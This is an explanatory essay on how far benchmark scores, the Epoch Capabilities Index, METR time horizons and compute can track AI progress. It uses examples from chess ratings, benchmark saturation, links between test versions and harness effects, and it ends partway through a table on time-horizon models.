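# Whether benchmark scores and compute track AI progress over short and long timescales

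## What it means for a proxy to hold across timescales

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Forecasters can rarely directly measure what they care about. For example, nobody publishes a yearly figure for the share of scientific research that machines can carry out alone. Forecasters therefore track something they can measure, called a proxy, and treat changes in it as a sign of changes in the progress or outcome it stands for, called the target.

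Four kinds of proxy are common. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed test, so a model that solves 400 of 500 programming problems scores 80%. An index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. A time horizon, the measure used by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled human takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, perhaps 10^25 for a large one. It is the only one of the four that measures an input, so a developer can know it before testing the model.

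Each of them matters only through its link to a target:

target = f(proxy)

Here f is whatever rule converts a level of the proxy into a level of the target. A dated forecast also needs a trend for the proxy itself, proxy = g(t), where t is time, so the full forecast is target = f(g(t)). Someone with two years of data can estimate f and g only over a narrow range. For the fit to hold over ten years, g must keep its form over the years ahead, and f must keep its form at proxy values that no system has yet reached. The rule f must also stay the same over time, so that a score of 150 implies the same level of the target in 2036 as in 2026. Finally, the proxy's unit must stay the same, because changing a test's questions or scoring makes it a new proxy, even if it keeps its name.

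Scale invariance means that the relation between proxy and target, or the slope of a trend, stays the same whatever time span it is measured over. Steady doubling qualifies because its slope is constant on a logarithmic axis. A short record is weak evidence of scale invariance, as a toy example shows. Suppose a proxy starts at 100 and rises by exactly 10 points a year, and the target is the number of research tasks per week that an imaginary laboratory hands over entirely to AI. The count is 1,000 at the start, 1,457 after one year and 2,000 after two. Relation A is a straight line, target = 1,000 + 50 × (proxy − 100). Relation B is an exponential, target = 1,000 × 2^((proxy − 100)/20). Both match the first and last counts, and each misses the middle one by 43 tasks, A too high and B too low.

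| Years from start | Proxy | Relation A | Relation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 110 | 1,500 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 120 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 130 | 2,500 | 2,828 |
| 5 | 150 | 3,500 | 5,657 |
| 10 | 200 | 6,000 | 32,000 |

At ten years, B gives more than five times as many tasks as A. B reaches 32,000 tasks in year 10, but A does not reach that number until year 62. These gaps arise even though the proxy itself behaved perfectly throughout. A third year of counts would begin to separate the two curves, but it would not rule out a relation that follows A for five years and then changes, perhaps because the tasks still left to humans are harder.

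### Calendar time, compute and task length

"Scale" can mean calendar time, amount of compute or task length, and a trend that is steady along one of these may not be steady along another. Computer chess has a long enough record to show this difference. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) assembled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, with each program's computing power and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, so a player with a 242-point Elo lead should score about 80% of them.

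The programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo a year, and 242 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute grew 38% a year, or 0.14 of a tenfold increase, which accounts for about 34 (0.14 × 242) of the 37.6 Elo gained each year. The yearly gain therefore depended largely on how fast chess programmers got bigger machines. If compute had grown 19% a year, the same 242 Elo per tenfold increase would have produced only about 18 Elo a year, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the yearly trend alone would have overestimated the gain by a factor of two.

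The relation between compute and performance can also change over time. In the same work, Thompson and colleagues estimated that BP's success rate in drilling for oil rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute but fell by 14 points a year at constant compute, as the easier wells ran out. By those estimates, BP had to slightly more than double its compute every year to keep its success rate constant. In chess, better software reduced the compute needed for a given level of play. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted in a 2013 post on when AI might arrive that IBM's Deep Blue played at world-champion level in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and that a program called Deep Junior did so in 2003 with a hundredth of that. The figure of 242 points probably includes some of this software progress, because programs and machines improved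 over the same decades and a regression on compute alone cannot separate their effects. When it planned its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed.

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and a "ply" is one move by one player. If each position allows ten moves, looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six plies ahead takes 1,000,000. In this simplified tree, each extra ply multiplies the compute needed by ten, however deep the program already looks. But the number of years per extra ply depends entirely on how fast compute grows. It is about seven years if compute grows 38% a year, and longer if growth slows. Time horizons raise a similar difficulty, because a steady doubling over calendar time does not establish that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as hard as going from one-month to two-month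 tasks. Each doubling might require a larger multiple of compute than the one before. If developers' spending accelerated to match, the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate until the spending slowed.

### A bend in the trend, or a drift in meaning

The forecast f(g(t)) can go wrong in g or in f. The proxy's trend, g, may bend, so that the proxy reaches the predicted level early, late or never. Or the trend may continue as predicted while f changes, so that a given level of the proxy no longer implies what it used to. More careful curve-fitting can help with the first problem but not the second.

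In a 2013 post, MIRI asked for a measure that avoids both problems. Progress on it should be predictable enough to extrapolate, and reaching a given level should robustly imply the arrival of strong AI. MIRI knew of no such measure. More recently, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, granted that a line that has been steady for many years often holds for another year or two, but said it is harder to know what height of the line corresponds to important outcomes. This difference in difficulty depends largely on how far ahead the forecast looks. Next year's systems resemble this year's, and people who use them have some sense of what a few more points will bring. Hardly anyone has that sense ten years ahead, so the forecast depends mostly on f.

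A bend in a trend can come from a change in how progress is measured. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the association's top ratings from 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps and expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no jumps of ten years or more, but it found one of four years in 2008, when the association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Part of the jump came from better software and part from the faster test machine.

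Chess as a whole drifted in meaning. Claude Shannon, who wrote on computer chess in 1949, conceded that the problem had no practical importance but hoped it would lead to progress on more significant ones. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a study of contests between humans and machines, says chess was seen, to some extent, as a representative measure of intelligence until a conceptually simple algorithm beat one of the best players of the time. Ratings kept rising afterwards. By July 2021 the program Stockfish was rated 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Few people took the later gains as evidence that general intelligence was approaching. The unit had also changed somewhat, since the series that Thompson and colleagues assembled uses games against humans up to 2006 and games between programs from then on.

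Chess strength may never have implied general intelligence, in which case the relation between them did not drift and Deep Blue only revealed that it had never held. A forecaster in 1990 could not have told this apart from drift, because no one could test the relation at the top of the scale until a machine played at that level.

A relation can also be so loose that no result would count against it. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) compared the processing power of machines with that of brains, and found that chess machines had reached champion level at about 3% of human power on his scale. He took this as support for the scale, reasoning that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. But the passage gives no independent estimate of that efficiency. Moravec could have explained a result of 1% or 10% in the same way, so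 the agreement lends the proxy little support.

### The chess forecast and the 2020 expert study

Chess also supplied the field's favourite example of a successful forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997. Experts who relied on judgement had done worse. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would defeat the world champion. MIRI lists 43 of their answers, and only one was 1997. Thirteen were too early, 28 were too late (eleven of these were 2010 or later), and one was "never". According to MIRI, a simple extrapolation Ray Kurzweil made in 1990 was almost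 exactly right.

This is good evidence for one kind of extrapolation. Russell and Norvig had some thirty years of data and looked two years ahead. Their proxy was also nearly the same thing as their target, since an Elo rating is by construction a prediction of who beats whom, so its meaning had almost no room to drift. Even so, the date depends on what counts as surpassing. Deep Blue won its match by 3½ to 2½, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that such a win does not show a higher rating than Kasparov's. On the Swedish list, the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006. The two definitions give dates nine years apart, even though chess has one of the best measures AI has ever had.

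Most forecasts of interest concern something much vaguer, such as human-level machine intelligence, for which Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw no metric at all. To find out what researchers should work on first, they ran a Delphi study, which collects expert opinion over successive rounds. Participants proposed questions, the organisers merged these into a list, and participants then scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, whether from historical data or from near-term progress, received the highest mean importance (4.62). Participants also thought it important to ask how effective long-term forecasting can be (4.10), which the paper defines as forecasting more than five years ahead, but they gave that question the lowest mean feasibility (2.13).

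These scores are best read as a record of what a dozen informed people found pressing and difficult. The organisers invited 32 experts, of whom 15 responded and 12 completed the scoring. Participants could skip items, so only eight rated the importance of validation and nine the feasibility of the long-term question. The mean importance of validation was 4.62, with a standard deviation of 0.74 and a standard error of about 0.26, so its lead over the runner-up, how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54), is too small to be meaningful. Its lead over the average importance score, 3.83, is more reliable. The feasibility score for the long-term question is likewise well below the average of 3.35 but close to the next lowest, 2.38.

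Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left open whether near-term progress can validate a longer forecast before that forecast comes due. They cite Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which guided expectations about semiconductors for nearly fifty years, but also a limit of roughly five years that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner suggested for geopolitical forecasts. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gave a reason for doubt that applies to both forecasters and methods. If a catastrophe has a true probability of 2% a year, anyone who says 0% will have the better record until it happens. The chance that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so a decade of scoring would usually favour the forecaster who said 0%. Sempere added that habits that work over short periods, such as expecting things to change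 slowly, may be the wrong ones for long periods.

There may also be a trade-off between the two failures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that smooth trends are easier to find in measures far removed from any particular task. Their example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss may improve continuously with computing resources, but nobody has a good account of what a given loss implies for future tasks. Performance on the tasks themselves is more informative about the target but often changes abruptly. A forecaster who chooses a proxy because its trend is smooth may therefore be accepting a less certain f.

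*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and directed and checked by human researchers, found that the field still lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods. It also found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A benchmark that saturates that quickly cannot by itself provide the series of scores needed to test a five-year forecast.

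## Putting benchmark scores on one lasting scale

A benchmark separates models only while they get some of its questions right and some wrong. Two models that both score 0% may differ greatly in ability, and so may two that both score 100%. Scores therefore track progress only over a limited range of ability. When models improve quickly, they soon pass the top of that range, and the benchmark saturates.

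Scores on mathematics tests in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* show that a single test can track progress for only a small part of the record. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, which left later models almost no room to improve. On OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 91% in August 2025. A forecaster who followed only GSM8K would have seen progress appear to stop in 2023, while one who followed only OTIS Mock AIME would have seen almost no progress for over a year and then a sudden jump.

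Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best score was then about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 98%.

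Even this short series mixes scores from two versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (June 2026) replaced the original set with a corrected one of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the failures in 2025 may therefore have been due to errors in the answer key. Measuring how much models improved between the two dates would require running the 2025 models on the corrected set.

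### How Epoch joins the tests

If one test covers only a short stretch of progress, many tests of different difficulty might together cover a long one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the ECI on this principle. It resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The formula is:

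score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. A high α means the score climbs from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability, as it would if all the questions were about equally hard. σ is the link function, an S-shaped curve that converts a distance on the capability scale into a score.

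Running the formula backwards turns a score into a distance:

C_m − D_b = (1/α_b) × ln(score/(1 − score))

The logarithm on the right is the "logit" of the score. If α = 1, a model that scores 88% is about two units above the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2.0. A model that scores 27% is about one unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1.0. The two models are therefore about three units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart. Chess ratings use the same curve with a different unit, and at α = 1 one unit of capability corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

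A single benchmark can't supply these numbers, because comparing its difficulty with that of other tests requires models with scores on more than one. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy test and model Y scores 27% on a hard one, and no model has taken both. Y might be far better than X or far worse, because raising Y's capability and the hard test's difficulty by the same amount leaves every predicted score unchanged.

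If a third model, Z, scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, and α = 1 for both tests, then Z's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore two units more difficult. Y has the same capability as Z. X is one unit more capable than Y and Z, so it should score 50% on the hard test, which it never took.

Real data never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted the values to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Their data held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model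 does little to link the benchmarks to one another.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its public index, the ECI, Epoch rescales the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one unit of C equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4, at 1.60 in the paper's units, has an ECI score of 125.

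Epoch has since changed the fitting procedure. The new one, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, models the scatter of scores around the prediction with a Beta distribution, which can't produce values below 0% or above 100%. The expected scatter is widest in the middle of the range. If it is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, it is about 4.4 points at 95%, so a miss of a given size affects the fit more near the ceiling. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and the interval around any other model gives the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

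Some pairs of benchmarks have few or no models in common. In the table that accompanies *Interpreting ECI*, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and 7% or less on OTIS Mock AIME. At scores this low, a few lucky answers make a large difference, since at α = 1 a score of 7% is two units above a score of 1%. No model in the table has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so the distance between those two depends entirely on other tests in between.

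Ho and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness at the top of the scale. The newest benchmarks have few high scores, and when nearly all of a benchmark's results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, the fit tends to overestimate that benchmark's difficulty.

### Whether the gaps mean anything

Ranking models requires only that higher scores go with higher capability. Claims about the speed of progress also require an interval scale, on which a one-unit difference represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. The ECI is an interval scale only if its link function is right, and benchmark scores alone can't establish that.

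Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Replace each C with K = e^C, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and replace the link function with one that takes a logarithm first:

score = σ(α × (ln K − D))

Every predicted score and the order of the models stay the same, but the two equal gaps of 1 have become gaps of 4.7 and 12.7. If the models came out a year apart, progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second. No benchmark result could support one scale over the other, because both predict the same scores. Epoch's formula rules out the second scale by requiring every benchmark to follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. This requirement is convenient and not unreasonable, but nothing about the tests guarantees that they meet it.

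Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It fit about as well as the S-curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%, so these fits give no reason to prefer the S-curve. The table below shows how much capability different rises in score represent under each of these links and under the probit, which uses the normal distribution. In each column, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as one unit.

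| Rise in score | S-curve (logistic) | Probit | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 27% to 50% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% to 88% | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 88% to 98% | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The choice between the S-curve and the clipped line hardly matters for mid-range scores, but it matters a lot near the ceiling, where the last ten points count for nearly five times as much under the S-curve. Gaps between models are more reliable when both models have mid-range scores on several shared tests.

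The tests also change with the models, because designers choose questions that separate current systems. The benchmarks of 2026 therefore differ from those of 2022 in kind as well as number. If newer tests cover a narrower range of difficulty, the same improvement in a model produces a larger rise in score. The slope α should account for this, but it does so correctly only if the curves share one shape. The mix of skills can also shift. When designers add many hard tests of coding and mathematics, "general capability" reflects those skills more heavily, and models that are strong in them move up the scale. This could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

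Epoch AI's claims for the index are fairly modest, though they go beyond ranking models. Its *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and calls absolute values meaningless by themselves, but describes the scale as linear. In theory, Epoch says, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch also warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, and that values may shift slightly as new results come in.

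Comparing two editions of Epoch's own figures gives a rough test of these claims. *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 at 149.6, Grok 4 at 145.9 and o3 at 144.3. Epoch AI's later *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists them at 150.0, 147.4 and 146.8. The order stayed the same, but GPT-5's lead over o3 shrank by 40%, from 5.3 points to 3.2, although neither model had changed. The later values may well be better, since they rest on more data. Still, if 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the revision cut GPT-5's lead from just over one doubling to about two-thirds of one.

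The order is less certain among models with similar scores. In the later table, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.5, o3-pro, Grok 4, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all include 147, so the ranking within that group is weak evidence about which model is better. Models with the same index can also differ sharply on a particular test. In the earlier table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 all have an index of 138.6, but they scored 73%, 64% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern between developers, with Claude models doing better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires reading images.

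Other results are more favourable to Epoch. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. The median estimate of the best models' yearly gain was 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks that major developers publish scores for with those they don't. Models came out only 0.12 units more capable on the published kind, a difference that chance could easily produce. Broad distances on the scale therefore don't depend heavily on any one test. But all these refits used the same S-curve, so their agreement doesn't show that the curve has the right shape.

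Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from the index with an outside measure, METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the index measures something more than the quirks of its component tests. But it doesn't settle how the scale should be spaced, because the fit implies that the time horizon itself grows exponentially with capability. Someone who thinks capability grows in proportion to task length will see exponential progress in the same data where Epoch sees steady progress.

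The choice between C and K affects forecasts mainly beyond the range of the data. Within that range, a forecaster can get the same answer from either scale by adjusting the conversion to the target. Beyond it, straight-line forecasts on the two scales differ, because a straight line on one is a curve on the other. In the example above, C rises from 1 to 2 in the first year, so a straight line puts it at 4 in year three. A straight line through the first two values of K puts K at 16.7 in year three, which corresponds to a C of only 2.8. Even a perfect interval scale would not determine how its values convert to the target.

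### Linking an old version to a new one

Epoch's method places different tests on one scale. A simpler case arises when a test's designers replace it with a revised version and want to keep the series going. The standard approach is to run a set of models on both versions and fit a regression:

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score) + error

Here g is the transformation the analyst has chosen, such as a logarithm or a logit. The constant a measures a uniform change in difficulty, and the slope b measures how much the revision has stretched the scale. If b = 1, the analyst can join the two series by adding a constant. Otherwise, the analyst also has to rescale one of the series to avoid a false change of pace at the join.

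*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public evidence up to August 2026, applied this regression to the seven systems with time horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's task suite. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Five doublings, a 32-fold increase, became about six, a 65-fold increase. Splicing the newer values onto the older ones would make the doubling time appear to fall from six months to five even if progress had been steady.

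The interval only just excludes 1, so there is some evidence of stretching, but it is not strong. Removing one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system produced the result. The regression treats the old values as exact. Measurement error in them would usually pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the true stretch could be somewhat larger than 1.206.

Costa's other case compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems that had scores on both. On the logit scale the slope was 0.976 (95% CI 0.793 to 1.159), which looks like a shift in difficulty without stretching. The slope was 1.312 on a linear scale, which uses raw percentages, and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. The same twelve scores appear to show no stretching, moderate stretching or a near doubling, depending on the choice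 of g.

An example shows how the logit and linear results can both be right. If the new test is exactly one logit harder than the old one and otherwise identical, a model with 80% on the old test should score about 60% on the new one, and a model with 90% should score about 77%. The 10-point gap between them grows to 17 points, although it is the same size in logits. Raw percentages compress differences near 100%, so moving to a harder test spreads the models out again. This makes a logit or probit scale a more natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but it doesn't prove that either is correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so a constant shift would be partly a coincidence.

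Small samples limit both results. A regression slope has a standard error of roughly

SE(b) = s / √(Σ(x − x̄)²)

where s is the typical miss of the fitted line, x is each system's transformed old score, and x̄ is the average of those scores. The METR interval implies a standard error of about 0.07. According to Costa's calculations, both comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it was about 25% or larger. To detect a departure of 10% with the same reliability would take about 31 shared systems for the METR suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the same scatter and the same spread of scores.

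Under the formula, doubling the spread of old scores halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many models. Seven models spread across the old scale can therefore give a smaller standard error than twenty recent models with nearly equal scores. Low-scoring models are often hard to get, because developers withdraw old systems.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. Its 62 systems are a selected sample, which Costa calls an audit sample and not a census, so its percentages don't describe AI evaluation in general. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results the audit analysed, so there were few independent measurements to check METR's against. The audit also reports large gaps in public data on training compute. The linking results come from simple regressions that others can repeat, and they are useful mainly for showing how little can be established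 from six or seven shared systems.

### When the conditions change and the test doesn't

Other factors can raise a score while the model and the questions stay the same. Costa lists several, including how the model is prompted, how much computation it may use while answering, and how its answers are scored. For agents, which are models that act over many steps, the score also depends on the harness, the software that passes them information and carries out their actions.

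ARC-AGI-3 provided a large and unusually clean example in September 2026. The test puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and goals by exploring (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for the same model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000.

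The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work without reconstructing it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none, 34 points above its score with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness. On games solved under both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

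Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. That 55-point gain is still very large, but the other 37 points of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness. On a logit scale, the harness accounts for most of the gap, about 6.4 units compared with about 3.0 for the model's improvement.

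Developers sell models together with tools for managing memory, so someone who wants to know what a customer could do with Astra may reasonably prefer the higher score, 99.9%. To build a series over time, an analyst has to keep the harness the same or run at least some models under both harnesses and report the difference separately. No single correction is likely to fit every system, because a model that made poor use of the Standard harness may gain more from an adapter than another model would.

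Errors in the test itself can do similar damage, and they often stay hidden until models are good enough to run into them. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software problems, and automated tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those 138 problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

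The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model at 80% would have solved 95% of what was solvable. At α = 1, Epoch's formula would put that model 1.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the ceiling were 100%, but 3.0 units above if it were 84%. With the 100% ceiling, progress would seem to stall as models came close to mastering the valid problems. Prior exposure has the opposite effect, because a model trained on the accepted fix can reproduce it and pass a test that a sound but different solution would fail. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

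Analysts can build a known floor and ceiling into the formula:

score = L + (U − L) × σ(α × (C − D))

L is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and U is the highest score that valid answers can reach. Ho and colleagues' basic formula runs from 0% to 100%, though they recognised that real benchmarks can have such limits. To estimate U, someone has to read the failed answers, which is expensive, and for most benchmarks nobody does it.

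### Checks before joining two series

Before joining two series, an analyst should check whether both used the same questions, scoring, harness, number of attempts and computing budget for each answer. If any of these changed, the best remedy is to rerun several older models under the new conditions. If that isn't possible, the forecast's uncertainty should include the effect of the change, which can be tens of points, as with the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

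The next check is for scores near the floor or the ceiling. Ho and colleagues kept only scores between 5% and 95% when they simulated benchmark data, and that range is a sensible default for real data too. Someone who can judge whether the answer key is right should review a sample of the questions that the best models still fail, because those failures determine the true ceiling.

The choice of shared systems matters as much as the formula that links the two versions. The systems should span the old scale and come from several developers, since models from one company may share strengths that raise their scores on the new version. The analyst should report the slope with its interval and repeat the fit with each system left out in turn. An interval that includes 1 doesn't show that the two versions are interchangeable. The interval for MMLU and MMLU-Pro includes both 1 and 0.8, and a slope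 of 0.8 would make five years of steady progress look like four. With enough shared systems, it is better to fit the link on some of them and test how well it predicts the new scores of the others.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the whole forecast with a different link function, such as a probit or a clipped line in place of the S-curve. The choice hardly matters if the forecast date moves by three months, but if it moves by three years, the analyst should either publish the range or keep the series separate and forecast from the newer one alone, over a shorter period.

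## Using task length as the measure

The ECI's unit comes from a statistical fit, so a point on it has no meaning apart from the benchmarks behind it. METR's unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, comes from outside AI. If an hour of human work means the same thing everywhere on the scale, one measure can cover GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely finish a line of code, and the agents of 2026.

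### How METR measures a time horizon

The original measurement, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks, such as writing a script that converts data to another format (56 minutes) |
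| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering problems in machine learning |

Kwa and colleagues timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. These professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

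Each model then attempted every task about eight times through a harness. Automatic scoring turned each attempt into a pass or a fail. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and α is the steepness of the curve. This is the ECI's S-curve with log h as capability and log t as difficulty, except that METR takes difficulty from human timings.

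With natural logarithms, the 80% time horizon is h/4^(1/α), where h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours and an α of 0.86 therefore has an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

### Whether success on short tasks predicts success on long ones

Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Across the original suite, the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. Much of that came from the difference between tasks of a few seconds and all the others. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, a post critical of the measure, refitted the line without SWAA, the set of tasks that take a few seconds. The slope barely changed, but the share of variation explained fell to about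 half. A narrower range of lengths should lower that share somewhat, but two tasks of equal length can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simple account of the decline in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate then halves with each additional h of task length:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

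An agent with a one-hour 50% time horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% time horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32. Because the formula has only one parameter, a success rate measured at any task length is enough to predict the rate at every other length.

METR's results for three models on the original suite allow a test. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts relaying METR's results.

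| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% predicted by Ord's model | 80% from METR's fit | Ratio of METR's 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

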